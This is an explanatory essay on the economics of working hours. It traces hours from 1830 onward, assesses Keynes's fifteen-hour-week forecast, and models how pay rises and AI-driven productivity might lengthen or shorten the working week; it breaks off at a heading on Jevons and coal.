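# Will advanced AI lengthen or shorten human working hours?

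## Working hours since 1830 and Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In the early nineteenth century, factory workers in Britain and the United States worked roughly 65 to 70 hours a week. Paid working hours have since fallen a long way in most countries, though in some they have stopped falling. Economists, employers and trade unions have argued for almost as long about what part machines played in the decline. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of the writing, calculating and programming that office workers do, which has restarted the argument. Some people expect AI to shorten the working week, while others expect it to fill the day with more work.

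A machine that saves time can shorten the working day, leave it unchanged or eliminate the job. Suppose a program cuts the time a translator needs for a document from eight hours to four. She can go home at lunchtime, or translate a second document and earn twice as much. The agency can halve its rate, so that she needs the second document to earn what she earned before, or it can keep her and dismiss a colleague. Customers may also order translations that they would never have paid for at the old price. Judging which outcome is likely requires looking at what people did with the time that earlier machines saved, and being fairly careful about whose hours are counted.

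### Hours per worker and hours per person

Hours per worker are the average hours of paid work among people who have a job. Hours per person are the average across the whole adult or working-age population, so they fall when people work shorter weeks and also when fewer people work. Home production is unpaid work such as cooking, cleaning and childcare. Leisure is the time left after paid work, home production and basic needs such as sleep.

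Paid hours per worker and paid hours per person can move in opposite directions. Suppose one adult in a household of two has a 50-hour job and does 5 hours of housework, while the other has no job and does 50 hours of housework. Years later, the first has a 35-hour job and does 20 hours of housework, and the second has a 25-hour job and does 25 hours of housework. Paid hours per worker have fallen from 50 to 30, while paid hours per person have risen from 25 to 30. Neither adult has gained any leisure, because their totals of paid work and housework are still 55 and 50 hours.

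Between 1930 and 1970, American men aged 25 to 54 did less paid work and women did more, leaving the average for the two sexes almost unchanged. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) cites estimates that men's paid work fell from 44.7 hours a week to 40.1 while women's rose from 10.1 to 15.7, so the average went from 27.4 to 27.9. Over the same period, men's home production rose from 5.8 hours a week to 12.0, and women's fell from 45.9 to 39.1.

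Hours per worker and hours per adult also differ widely at any given time. *How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026) finds that 59% of people aged 15 and over worldwide have work and that they average 43 hours a week, which comes to about 25 hours a week per adult.

### Payrolls, memories and diaries

Almost everything known about hours before 1940 comes from employers. Payroll records measure paid hours precisely, and governments can collect them often. But they count paid holidays as work, omit unpaid work, and list a person with two half-time jobs as two people with short weeks. These recorded hours can differ greatly from the hours people actually work. In older records, many employers also reported the official schedule instead of actual hours. Between 1929 and 1932, the official full-time week in American manufacturing fell from 49.6 hours to 47.9, while actual weekly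 hours fell from 48.3 to 34.8.

Recall surveys instead ask people how many hours they worked last week, which picks up second jobs, the self-employed and unpaid overtime, but people's memories are unreliable. When researchers compared Americans' survey answers with diaries from 1985, the answers were too high, and the overstatement had probably grown over the previous twenty years, though some economists still dispute this finding. The two official American sources give different trends. Employers reported an average week of about 37 hours in 1966 and just over 32 in 1990, a fall of nearly five hours, while households reported about 40 and then just over 39, a fall of less than one. Second jobs and differences in the workers each survey covers explain part of this gap, but not all of it.

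Time diaries, in which people write down what they did through a whole day, come closest to the truth and are the best source on housework and leisure. They are expensive and cover only a few days in the lives of a modest number of people. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States has one from 1965 and that most European countries have no large-scale diaries from before the 1970s or 1980s. Any figure for leisure in 1830 or 1930 is therefore an estimate based on other evidence.

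### The long record

Working hours rose before they fell. In England, the first country to industrialise, the best evidence for this comes from criminal trials. Witnesses usually mentioned what they were doing at the time, and Voth (2001), in *The Longest Years*, treated these remarks much like a random sample of how people spent their waking hours. For example, if 45% of witnesses are at work and people are awake for sixteen hours a day, the average working day is a little over seven hours. Crimes cluster at certain times of day, so Voth gave more weight to witnesses from hours with few crimes.

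By this method, the average man in London and the North of England worked 2,576 hours a year in 1760, 3,328 in 1800 and 3,356 in 1830. The last figure is more than 64 hours a week with no holidays. The evidence that hours rose is strong, but the size of the rise is much less certain. The 1830 estimate is based on only 194 witnesses, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase since 1760 runs from 138 to 1,422 hours a year. Voth found that the lost leisure cancelled out the gain from the moderate growth in consumption over the same seventy years.

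Something similar may have happened in America. Robert Whaples, an economic historian at Wake Forest University, reviews estimates that hours per farm worker rose by 11 to 18% between 1800 and 1850, and that annual hours across the economy rose by around 10% over the century, as people left seasonal farm work for year-round jobs. The end of slavery, rather than machinery, brought one of the biggest reductions of the period, with annual hours of labour per head among African Americans falling by 26 to 35%.

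The series that most writers quote comes from Friedman (2015), *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, which puts the American full-time week at 69 hours in 1830, 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970. It splices three sources to cover the whole period. The 1830 figure matches one in the Weeks Report, a survey of manufacturers that the government published with the 1880 census. That figure is somewhat suspect because it covers factories at a time when most Americans farmed, and it comes from firms whose records happened to survive for fifty years. Another federal survey, the Aldrich Report of 1893, differs from the Weeks Report by as much as four hours in some years. Whaples concludes that the factory week was very long by modern standards and fell substantially between 1830 and 1890, which seems about as much as the data can support.

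From 1900 the evidence improves and hours fall faster. Factory hours dropped sharply around the First World War, and by 1919 workers had won the eight-hour day, six days a week. In the Great Depression the factory week fell from 48.0 hours in 1929 to 34.4 in 1934 because work was scarce. It climbed back to 44.2 during the Second World War, then settled at around forty. After 1970 hours barely changed. Friedman puts the average American worker's week at 38.5 hours in 1980, 39.2 in 2007 and 38.5 in 2012.

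"Flat since 1970" fairly describes the usual week of an employed American, but not American working time in general. Friedman's later figures match the level that households report, while the payroll series kept falling. Men's paid work in American time diaries fell from 51.6 hours a week in 1965 to 44.0 in 1981, though comparing early diary studies involves a good deal of guesswork. Figures for a normal week also miss longer holidays, which do affect annual hours. Those fell by about 11% per employed American between 1950 and 1979.

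Western Europe cut its hours about twice as fast. Over the same three decades, annual hours per employee in twelve of its countries fell by about 22%, from 2,170 to 1,698. Boppart and Krusell (2020) start from this contrast in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* and conclude that hours fall by a little below 0.5% a year across countries and over the long run, and that the postwar United States is the exception. In an earlier version (2016), they calculate that this decline roughly halves hours over 150 years. A World Economic Forum column on their findings, *How much will you work in the future?* (2016), puts the postwar fall in France and Germany at about 1% a year, against 0.45% for a wider set of mostly rich countries. The American exception has some importance for economics because many standard models assume constant hours in the long run, and their builders took that assumption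 largely from postwar America.

For the world as a whole, Andreescu and colleagues estimate that hours per worker fell from about 3,200 a year in 1800 to about 2,100 in 2025, with most of the decline between 1860 and 1980. They describe 35 to 40% of the rise in productivity as having gone into shorter hours. This sounds more generous than it is. Output per hour rose about 24-fold, so people who had kept to the hours of 1800 would now have 24 times the output per head. They have about 15 times, and the missing part is the 35 to 40%. As a rate, the same history looks much more modest: each 1% rise in productivity came with a fall in hours of about 0.15%. (Economists call this an elasticity of −0.15, an elasticity being the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent.)

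Some economists doubt that growing richer shortens work at all. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2016), in *How do Average Hours Worked Vary with Development?*, found that adults in poor countries work substantially longer than adults in rich ones, and many economists took this as confirmation of the historical trend. Gethin and Saez have since assembled labour force surveys from 160 countries and find only a weak link between development and working hours. In their data, hours per adult are lowest in poor and rich countries and highest in between. Working time falls with development among teenagers and older people, which they attribute to schools and public pensions, but it hardly changes among people aged 20 to 59. Americans in that age group, including those without jobs, averaged about 30 hours a week in 1900 and average about the same today. The working paper behind their article,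 *Global Working Hours* (2025), attributes this stability to men's shorter weeks and women's rising employment, which fully offset each other in many countries.

Andreescu and colleagues, by contrast, estimate that hours per working-age person have fallen by 38% since 1800. Some of the disagreement comes from age range, because they count everyone from 15 to 64 and so include the teenagers who went to school. Their series also begins a century earlier. Another source of disagreement is probably the unpaid work of wives and daughters on family farms, which nineteenth-century censuses recorded badly. The more of that work a historian adds to the early total, the larger the fall since then. The two groups agree that hours per worker have fallen a great deal, especially for men.

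### What Keynes wrote

In 1930, the British economist John Maynard Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. The short, playful essay began as an after-dinner talk for schoolboys and has become the standard reference for anyone who expects technology to free people from work.

Keynes wrote during a slump and wanted his readers to look past it. He estimated that capital growing at 2% a year would reach seven and a half times its size in a century, and that technical efficiency was also improving by more than 1% a year. From this he predicted that living standards in the "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, provided there were no important wars and no important increase in population. That is compound growth of 1.4 to 2.1% a year.

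Keynes's forecast that riches would bring leisure depends on a distinction between two kinds of need. People feel absolute needs, such as food and warmth, whatever their neighbours have. Relative needs are those whose satisfaction "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". Keynes granted that relative needs may have no limit, but he thought that absolute needs do, and that people might quite soon meet them and prefer to devote their "further energies to non-economic purposes". If a large part of what people buy meets relative needs, however, no amount of growth will bring them to the point where they stop wanting more.

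Keynes expected "technological unemployment" on the way to the fifteen-hour week, because ways of saving labour would arrive faster than new uses for it. He thought this would be a temporary maladjustment. He also guessed that within his own lifetime farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they then took. His guess for farming was, if anything, too cautious. Friedman notes that farmers and farm labourers made up nearly half of American workers in 1870 and are barely 1% of them now. But the people who left the farms kept working, first in factories and then in offices, shops and hospitals.

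Keynes gave the fifteen-hour week only a couple of sentences, and he meant it as a way to share out work. He thought that producing what people wanted might take even less labour. But he worried that the "old Adam" in everybody would be miserable with nothing to do, so he wanted society to spread the remaining work as widely as possible, and thought "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" would put off the problem for a good while. The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* makes this point and collects similar figures from the same years. The electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz foresaw a two-hour day. The technocrats, a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy, promised a sixteen-hour week. The designer Buckminster Fuller calculated that four million Americans working 364 hours a year could meet the country's basic needs. Some of these writers may only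 have meant to show how much industry could produce. Keynes was certainly making a prediction, though he also hedged the date, warning that avarice would have to remain a god "for a little longer still", by which he meant at least another hundred years.

### How the forecast has fared

Keynes's forecast for output has held up very well. Friedman, writing in 2015, found American output per head on course to reach about eight times its 1929 level by 2029, the top of Keynes's range. British output per head grew more slowly than that of most rich countries but was still a little over five times its 1931 level by 2011, according to Crafts. This growth came despite a world war and a large increase in population, both of which Keynes's forecast had assumed would not happen.

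Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week was far too low. Fifteen hours a week is 780 a year, but British men averaged 2,500 hours in 1931 and still averaged 1,840 in 2011. The American full-time week was 38.5 hours in 2012. Nothing in the data since then suggests a fall to fifteen hours by 2030.

Friedman considers the forecast roughly in line with the century before it, if a little optimistic, but it required hours to fall much faster. The working week fell from 69 hours to 47 in a hundred years, or about 0.4% a year, and another century at that pace would have brought it to about 31 hours. To reach fifteen, hours had to fall by more than 1.1% a year, roughly three times as fast as they ever had over such a long period. The estimate by Andreescu and colleagues gives a similar result. If output per head rises eightfold and hours respond to productivity as they have since 1800, a 47-hour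 week falls to about 33. To have both the eightfold living standard and the fifteen-hour week, with the same share of people in work, output per hour would have to rise about 25-fold in one century, while the world as a whole took more than two centuries to achieve a 24-fold rise.

Keynes's forecast failed for two separate reasons. He expected working hours to start falling much faster, but they never did so for long, even in Europe. The French and German rate of 1% a year would cut a 47-hour week to about 17 hours over a century, but it held only in the decades after the war. In the United States, even the usual slow decline stopped after forty years. Had it continued, his forecast would still have been sixteen hours too low.

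Crafts offers the best defence of Keynes. He points out that the working week describes only people who are still working, and British men now spend far longer in retirement than their grandfathers did. So he estimates how many hours a man of twenty can expect to have outside paid work over the rest of his life. He allows 2,922 of the 8,766 hours in a year for sleep, leaving 5,844. In 1931 a man of twenty could expect 47.1 more years of life, 4.7 of them in retirement. Working 2,500 hours a year for the other 42.4 years would take about 106,000 hours, leaving some 169,000 waking hours for everything else. A man of twenty in 2011 could expect 59.4 more years, 16.4 of them in retirement. Paid work would take about 79,000 hours and leave 268,000, which is 58% more than in 1931.

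To compare this with Keynes's forecast, Crafts estimated what a Keynesian of 1930 would have predicted for a whole life. He assumed a 780-hour working year, universal retirement at 65, and the life expectancy of 1961, which was about the best that demographers of the 1930s thought possible. These assumptions give a 53% rise in time outside paid work, which is smaller than the actual gain.

| Measure | Around 1930 | Keynes's forecast | Outcome |
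|---|---|---|---|
| US output per head | 1 | 4 to 8 times | on course for about 8 times by 2029 |
| UK output per head | 1 | 4 to 8 times | 5 times by 2011 |
| US full-time week | 47 hours | 15 hours | 38.5 hours in 2012 |
| UK men's working year | 2,500 hours | 780 hours | 1,840 hours in 2011 |
| Leisure and home production, UK man from age 20 | 169,000 hours | 259,000 hours (Crafts's reconstruction) | 268,000 hours in 2011 |
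| Leisure alone, UK man from age 20 | 157,000 hours | 246,000 hours (Crafts's reconstruction) | 223,000 hours in 2011 |

The correction is valid, but it does not make Keynes's prediction right. Retirement accounts for 69% of the gain in hours, and longer life accounts for about 8.8 of the 11.7 extra years of retirement. Working careers lengthened slightly, from 42.4 years to 43.0. Keynes was writing about what people would do once they no longer needed to work much, and that is not the situation of a man who works 43 years and then lives to 79. Before retirement, time outside paid work grew by only about 21%, and more than half of that came from holidays, which rose from 2.2 weeks a year to 5.8.

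Housework weakens the case further. As married women took jobs, men did more housework, and when Crafts separates this from leisure, men's lifetime leisure is up by 42%, against 56.5% in the Keynesian version. His figure for men's housework in 1931 is, as he says, an educated guess (half the 1971 level), but other guesses give increases of 37 to 48%, still below 56.5%. The gap is wider when leisure is measured as a share of waking life. It was 64% for the man of 2011, while Keynes would have expected about 84%. The calculation covers only men because nobody has the diaries needed to do the same for women in 1931.

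American evidence agrees with Crafts's on the size of the lifetime change. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimates, in figures Whaples reproduces, that the average male household head had 1.8 hours of leisure a day in 1880 and 5.8 in 1995. Some critics consider leisure at the end of life second-rate because people are less able to enjoy it. Crafts answers with British surveys in which people aged 65, 70 and 85 report more life satisfaction than people at any age between 20 and 65. He also thinks long retirement helps to explain the long working week. A man of 65 could expect to live another 18.3 years in 2011, against 11.4 in 1931, and so needed about 1.6 times the savings to live equally well, which is a strong reason not to cut the working week to fifteen hours at forty.

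### Why the week stayed long

Friedman checks whether each explanation of why Keynes's forecast failed fits the dates. The American workweek shrank for 140 years and then stopped shrinking within about a decade, so a cause that had been at work since 1870 cannot explain the halt by itself. Several of the explanations could be true at once.

- Higher pay makes people want more free time (the income effect) but also makes each free hour cost more in lost earnings (the substitution effect), and Keynes may have misjudged how nearly the two would cancel out.
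- Much of what people want is relative in Keynes's own sense, so their wants grew along with their neighbours' incomes.
- People get used to each new level of comfort and need a further rise to feel any better off.
- New goods kept appearing, and some of them, like the telephone and the car, became hard to live without once everybody else had one.
- Jobs became less unpleasant as people moved from fields and workshops into offices, though this shift was well under way long before the 1970s.
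- Output per head rose as Keynes said, but from the 1970s most American families saw little of the increase, which is Friedman's own explanation and the one that best fits his dates.
- People took much of their free time as longer schooling and longer retirement, and then had to pay for the retirement.
- Unions and legislators did most of the work of shortening the week, as Andreescu and colleagues argue, and unions had lost much of their strength by the 1980s.
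- Work gives people company and something to do, and the old Adam may simply want more than three hours of it a day.

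## How higher pay changes the hours people choose

In 1930, the year Keynes published his essay, the British economist Lionel Robbins pointed out that a rise in hourly pay pushes working hours in two directions. People can afford more free time, but each hour off costs them more in lost wages. Keynes counted on the first effect and overlooked the second. In a passage that Econlib quotes, the economists Gary Becker and Luis Rayo attribute this to the English gentlemen he associated with, who could afford leisure and lost no wages by taking it because they lived on income from land and investments. Most people who have grown richer since then have done so through their pay.

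### Two effects of a pay rise

Higher pay affects the hours people choose in two ways. Suppose a woman earns £20 an hour, works 40 hours a week and spends the £800. Her pay then doubles to £40 an hour, but she must also pay a new flat tax of £800 a week, however long she works. She can still work 40 hours and spend £800, but an hour off now costs her £40 of spending instead of £20, so she has a reason to work longer. Economists call this the substitution effect. If the government then abolishes the tax, she is £800 a week richer at any number of hours, and she will probably use some of that to buy more goods and some to work fewer hours. Working less because she is richer is the income effect.

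Which effect wins depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal. Economists describe this with a number, σ (sigma): when a person's spending rises by 1%, the value she puts on one more pound falls by σ%. Someone who can choose her hours keeps working until the next hour is only just worth it, which happens when

pay per hour × value of an extra pound = burden of an extra hour.

Suppose her pay doubles and she keeps working 40 hours, so that her spending doubles as well. If σ is 1, an extra pound is now worth half as much to her. An hour's work earns twice as many pounds, so it brings the same satisfaction as before and she has no reason to change her hours. If σ is 2, an extra pound is worth a quarter as much, so an hour's work brings half the satisfaction it used to and she cuts her hours. If σ is 0.5, an hour's work brings about 40% more satisfaction than before and she works longer.

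The size of the change also depends on how quickly work becomes more tiresome as the week gets longer. θ (theta) measures this as the percentage by which a worker would lengthen her hours if her pay rose by 1% for too short a time to make her noticeably richer. Fukui (2026), in the lecture notes *Labor Supply Across Countries and Over Time*, shows that if a worker spends all her pay, her hours are proportional to her pay raised to the power (1 − σ)/(σ + 1/θ). Higher pay therefore shortens the week when σ is above 1 and lengthens it when σ is below 1.

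Most macroeconomic models assume that the effects cancel. Robert King, Charles Plosser and Sergio Rebelo showed in 1988 which preferences allow an economy to grow steadily while hours stay constant. In their formula, which became standard, an extra hour of work bothers people as much as losing a fixed percentage of their spending. Suppose a 41st hour would bother the woman in the example as much as losing 2.5% of her spending, whether she spends £800 a week or £8,000. The pay for that hour is always a fortieth, or 2.5%, of what she already earns. However much her pay rises, the extra hour is no more or less worthwhile to her, so she keeps working 40 hours.

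### A rule for falling hours

Boppart and Krusell keep this structure but assume that the same hours become slightly more burdensome as people grow richer. They replace hours, h, in the formula with h × c^(ν/(1−ν)), where c is consumption and ν (nu) sets the strength of the added income effect. They prove that, among preferences that stay the same over time, only this class lets consumption grow and hours change at constant rates while productivity grows at a constant rate. Setting ν to zero gives the older preferences.

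It follows that when productivity rises by a factor g, hours change by a factor g^(−ν) and consumption rises by a factor g^(1−ν). Boppart and Krusell estimate ν from rough historical averages, in which productivity grows 2% a year and hours fall 0.4% a year. Since 1.02^(−0.2) is about 0.996, ν is about 0.2, so people take about a fifth of each productivity gain as time off and the rest as goods.

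A model with ν chosen to match the average trend in hours will fit that average by construction. A harder test is whether hours keep falling at the same pace as countries get richer, and the evidence on this is mixed. In 25 countries between 1870 and 1998, yearly hours per head fell by about 0.46% a year, though many of the earliest figures are extrapolations. Across all countries with postwar data, they fell by 0.34% a year. In the United States, weekly hours per worker fell by 0.32% a year between 1830 and 2015, but by only 0.21% a year after 1970. If productivity grew at 2% a year throughout, these rates imply a ν between 0.1 and 0.23.

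Hours per person in the postwar United States hardly fell at all. Boppart and Krusell attribute this to the rise in the share of people with jobs, which their theory leaves out because it describes only how long each worker works. The American exception has in any case become less striking. Americans worked much more than people elsewhere in the 1990s, but about half of that gap has since reversed, as Birinci, Karabarbounis and See (2026) found in *Why Do Americans No Longer Work So Much More Than Non-Americans?*

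With ν at 0.2, the elasticity of hours with respect to pay is −0.2. A 40-hour week therefore falls to 40 × 2^(−0.2), or about 35 hours, if pay doubles, and to about 25 hours if pay rises tenfold. For the week to fall to Keynes's fifteen hours, pay has to rise by a factor of (40/15)^5, or about 135. At 2% growth a year, pay takes 35 years to double, 116 to rise tenfold and almost 250 to rise 135-fold. If AI raised the growth of pay to 10% a year, the 135-fold rise would take about 50 years.

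This extrapolation assumes that ordinary workers' pay keeps up with productivity, which is a separate question from how much AI can produce. It also assumes that people's tastes stay the same far outside the range on record, since world output per hour has risen only about 24-fold since 1800. Finally, it assumes that workers can choose their hours and that they respond to higher pay by shortening their weeks.

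That last assumption may well fail. Jobs tend to require a large block of hours, because a person has to commute, keep up with colleagues and stay in practice whether she works 10 hours or 40. Krusell, Olsson and Boppart (2017), in *Labor Supply in the Future*, therefore expect the share of people who work to keep shrinking. An average of 25 hours could mean that everybody works 25 hours, or that about 60% of today's workers still work 40 and the others have stopped. In a model of the United States by the same three economists, the rich, those who find work most unpleasant and those with the lowest productivity stop working soonest. When the model is projected to 2060, average hours fall, and women with young children are the first group to leave work.

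### Do people in richer countries work less?

Comparing countries at different income levels is another way to estimate the elasticity. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2017), in *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, collected household surveys from 80 countries and concentrated on 49 where the surveys ran all year and asked about actual hours in all jobs. Adults in the poorest third of countries worked an average of 28.5 hours a week, compared with 19.0 in the richest third. That 9.5-hour gap is twice the fall in American hours per adult over the twentieth century. Each 1% increase in output per hour was associated with about 0.15% fewer hours worked.

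The same surveys cover individuals, so Bick and colleagues could also test whether hours depend on the worker's own wage or on something else about living in a rich country. They found that hours fall by about 0.10% for each 1% rise in the wage among workers pooled from all the core countries, and that this figure hardly changes when they compare only workers within the same country. This is what the income effect predicts, and it makes schools, pensions and labour laws less likely to be the whole explanation.

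The relationship between pay and hours within a country changes as the country develops. In most poor countries, better-paid workers have shorter weeks. In the richest countries, they work about as long as other workers or longer. In the United States, the best-paid now work the longest hours, which they did not do a century ago. Knowing that average hours fall as a country grows richer therefore does little to predict which of its workers will work less.

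The link between higher pay and shorter hours across countries is also weaker in newer data. When Fukui applies the same calculation to the larger dataset of Gethin and Saez, the elasticity shrinks to −0.08. Gethin and Saez go further and argue that individual choice is not the main explanation. Countries with higher taxes on labour have shorter hours, which looks like a substitution effect, since taxes reduce the pay people lose by taking an hour off. But this link disappears once they account for working-time regulation and the spread of formal jobs. They think hours fall at the top of the income scale because governments limit them.

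The choice of elasticity makes an enormous difference to the projection:

| Elasticity of hours with respect to pay | Week after pay doubles | Week after pay rises tenfold | Rise in pay needed for a 15-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 (historical trend) | 35 hours | 25 hours | 135-fold |
| −0.15 (49 countries) | 36 hours | 28 hours | about 690-fold |
| −0.08 (newer data) | 38 hours | 33 hours | about 210,000-fold |

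The last column shows that if the smallest estimate is right, higher pay alone will never bring a fifteen-hour week. The numbers in that column are not forecasts.

### What makes free time more or less attractive

σ and the burden of work are summaries, and several things could change them. If people have new reasons to spend, an extra pound keeps its value for longer and σ is lower. If work becomes pleasanter, people will do more of it at the same pay, and if free time becomes more enjoyable they will do less.

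Keynes's relative wants are a reason to expect a low σ. When everybody's pay doubles, a person who wants a better house than her neighbours' is no closer to having one, so she still has good reason to earn more. Juliet Schor argued in *The Overworked American* (1991) that employers pass on productivity gains as higher pay and seldom offer shorter hours instead. Families spend the rise, get used to what they have bought and need another, which Schor called a cycle of work and spend. Samuel Bowles and Yongjin Park found in 2005 that people in rich countries work longer where incomes are more unequal, as one would expect if they were trying to keep up with the people above them.

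Richard Freeman, a labour economist at Harvard, thinks Keynes underrated how strongly pay induces people to work long and hard, even once they are comfortable. In Freeman's words, the contest between the two effects of higher pay was "more of a fair race" than Keynes supposed. On this view, people in unequal countries work longer because an extra hour may lead to a much better-paid job, so envy isn't needed to explain their hours. Explaining long hours by relative wants also runs into Friedman's objection about dates, because people presumably compared themselves with their neighbours while hours were still falling quickly. And Schor's estimate that employed Americans worked about 160 hours a year more in 1987 than in 1969 is hard to reconcile with time diaries, which show men's paid work falling for much of that period.

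New goods work in a similar way, because they give people a fresh reason to earn. American output per head is on course to be about eight times its 1929 level, so if the same share of people had jobs, a working week of about five hours would produce what Americans consumed in 1929. Hardly anyone works so little, partly because nobody sells a 1929 standard of living and few employers offer five-hour jobs, so the comparison is limited evidence of what people want. New goods have also arrived quickly while hours were falling. Electric light, cars and radio all came in the decades when the American week shrank fastest, and some of them made free time more fun.

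The evidence on how pleasanter work affects hours is mostly indirect. Boppart, Krusell and Olsson tried to reproduce American hours from 1960 to 2008, accounting for changes in taxes, population, inequality and the pay gap between men and women. None of these could explain why so many women took jobs. To fit the data, they had to assume that the burden of working was about five and a half times as large for women in the 1960s as in 2008. This burden covers anything that puts a person off a job, including a lack of childcare, hostile employers and housework. They inferred its size from the behaviour it is meant to explain, and they say its causes need more study.

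Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues (2022) argue in *Structural Change in Labor Supply and Cross-Country Differences in Hours Worked* that as poorer countries develop, people move from self-employment into wage jobs, and the fixed costs of holding a wage job fall. They argue that both changes affect how many people work and for how long, separately from any change in what people want.

Cheaper entertainment is the main alternative to higher pay as an explanation for shorter working hours. Alexandr Kopytov, Nikolai Roussanov and Mathieu Taschereau-Dumouchel argue in *Cheap Thrills* (2023) that free time is worth more when the things people do with it cost less. The price of recreation has fallen relative to other prices for about a century, and they estimate that this explains a large part of the fall in working hours in rich countries. But wages rose over the same century, and the effects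 of two steady trends are hard to separate. Entertainment in the United States also kept getting cheaper after 1970, when the working week was shrinking more slowly than before.

Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Charles and Erik Hurst studied a narrower case in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2017). American men in their twenties had cut their working hours more than older men had, and since 2004 they had shifted much of their free time to computer games. To measure how much games contributed to the shorter hours, the economists estimated how people divide their free time as they get more of it. Young men's gaming time grows faster than their total free time, so better games make time off work much more valuable to them. The economists calculated that improvements in games and other recreational computing explain about half the rise in young men's leisure, and would have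 reduced their paid hours by 1.5 to 3%.

Men without jobs also have more time to play, and demand for workers without degrees was weak in these years, so the estimate depends heavily on how well the method separates the effect of better games from that of worse jobs. Even the top of the range is a reduction of only about an hour in a 40-hour week. If AI makes entertainment much better, the effect could grow.

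### How the income effect changes the sign

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, November 2026) applies the same reasoning about pay and hours to a model in which AI both replaces work and creates it. Firms in the model make products by completing many small tasks. A person needs an hour for each task, while AI needs some computing power and about 12 minutes of human checking, and firms use whichever costs less. At the start, AI does a fifth of the tasks. Entrepreneurs spend their own unpaid time starting new projects, some of which become products and need staff.

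Esposito and Zhang then make two permanent changes at once, raising computing efficiency by 50% and cutting the basic effort of starting a project by 25%. Firms hand more tasks to AI, so each product needs fewer hired hours. But products become cheaper and sell more, and entrepreneurs launch new ones. In the main version, after fifteen years, hours saved on the original products have lowered total hired hours by 2.16%, while newer products and the staff hired to develop them have added 2.42%. Total hired hours rise by 0.27%.

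That version sets σ at 0.6. With the same technology and a different σ, the answer changes sign:

| σ | Hired hours after 15 years | Real wage | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no income effect) | +2.31% | +4.67% | +8.96% |
| 0.5 | +0.52% | +4.44% | +6.82% |
| 0.6 (main version) | +0.27% | +4.41% | +6.51% |
| 0.75 | −0.08% | +4.37% | +6.09% |
| 1 | −0.57% | +4.30% | +5.51% |

AI makes people richer in every row, and hours rise or fall depending on how much of the gain they want as free time. Hours switch from rising to falling somewhere between 0.6 and 0.75. For a worker who lives on her pay alone, the switch would come at 1, where the income and substitution effects cancel. Households in this model also own the firms, so their consumption rises by more than their wages, and their profits have an income effect without a substitution effect.

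The changes are small. A fall of 0.57% is about 14 minutes of a 40-hour week, and because the model counts total paid hours, the fall could equally mean that slightly fewer people are working. The size of the improvement is also an assumption. When Esposito and Zhang make computing more efficient but leave the effort of starting a project unchanged, hired hours in the main version fall by 0.03%, so the whole rise in hired hours comes from making projects easier to start. Wages in the model also adjust until everyone who wants work at the going rate has it, which rules out ordinary unemployment.

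In the first few years, the speed of the improvement matters more than σ. If existing firms need time to expand their sales, a sudden improvement cuts hired hours by 4.6% at once, and they take about three years to recover. If the improvement is spread over seven years, hired hours never fall by more than about 0.2%. When σ is 1, hired hours are still below their old level 25 years after a sudden improvement.

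The long-run fall in hours suggests that σ is well above 1. With θ at 0.5, the value Esposito and Zhang use, σ must be 1.75 to give an elasticity of −0.2. If σ were 0.6, a doubling of pay would have lengthened the working week by about 11%, but hours fell over two centuries as pay rose. Esposito and Zhang chose 0.6 because of evidence from lottery winners, whose prizes make them richer without changing their hourly pay. Swedish winners cut their earnings by about 10% of the extra income, and American winners by about 50%.

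Fukui uses the American figure to argue that σ lies between 0.04 and 0.8, too low for higher pay to shorten hours. But the calculation needs a value for 1/θ, and Fukui seems to have mistakenly used estimates of θ itself, 0.025 to 0.5. With θ at 0.5, the American winners imply a σ of about 3.3 and the Swedish ones about 0.3. The lottery evidence therefore doesn't settle whether higher pay lengthens or shortens hours, while the historical trend suggests a σ above 1. The table from Esposito and Zhang only covers values up to 1, so if the trend is the better guide, AI of the kind they describe would reduce hired hours by more than any row shows.

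None of this is visible in employment data yet. Across 72 American industries, job growth or loss by early 2026 was about the same whether language models could speed up much or little of the staff's work. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that their model predicts this result if AI spreads gradually, but that the result would look the same if AI had no effect.

### Working more before wages fall

Pay changes can affect hours before they happen. Many workers expect AI to reduce their pay later, and this can lead them to work more now. A person who can save will want to spend at a fairly even rate over her life. If she does, an extra pound is worth the same to her in every year, so she will work more in the years when an hour earns more. Economists call this intertemporal substitution.

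Suppose a woman's career has two equal halves, in an economy with no interest or inflation, and σ is 1.7 and θ is 0.5, the values Boppart, Krusell and Olsson use. If her pay never changes, she works 40 hours a week throughout. If she learns at the start that her pay will halve in the second half, she works about 48 hours a week in the first half and 34 in the second, and spends about a fifth less throughout. She works more in the first half for two reasons. She is poorer over her lifetime, which would have raised her hours to about 46 even if the pay cut had been immediate and permanent. She also shifts work into the years when her pay is higher. If she expects to earn nothing in the second half because AI will do her job, she works 55 hours a week in the first.

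*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect AI to take over much of the work. Each household spends less and saves more today, hoping to own a larger share of the AI that will do the work later. Since all of them do the same, none ends up with a larger share. The model leaves out hours, and its results probably overstate what real people would do. But people who cut their spending to save value an extra pound more, so by the reasoning above, those who can choose their hours would also work longer.

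Real workers may not behave like this, because many cannot choose to work 48 hours, do not see the fall coming, or doubt that their savings will keep their value. The effect also reverses for people who expect AI to bring them more income they do not have to work for, since they can work less now. A programmer with no savings could therefore work longer while one with a large shareholding in an AI company worked less, even if both held the same view of the technology.

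## Why faster tasks can create more work

Higher pay changes how many hours people want to work. A faster tool can also increase how much work other people want from them, even though each task takes less time. The English economist William Stanley Jevons explained how this happens in his 1865 book *The Coal Question*.

### Coal and sewing machines

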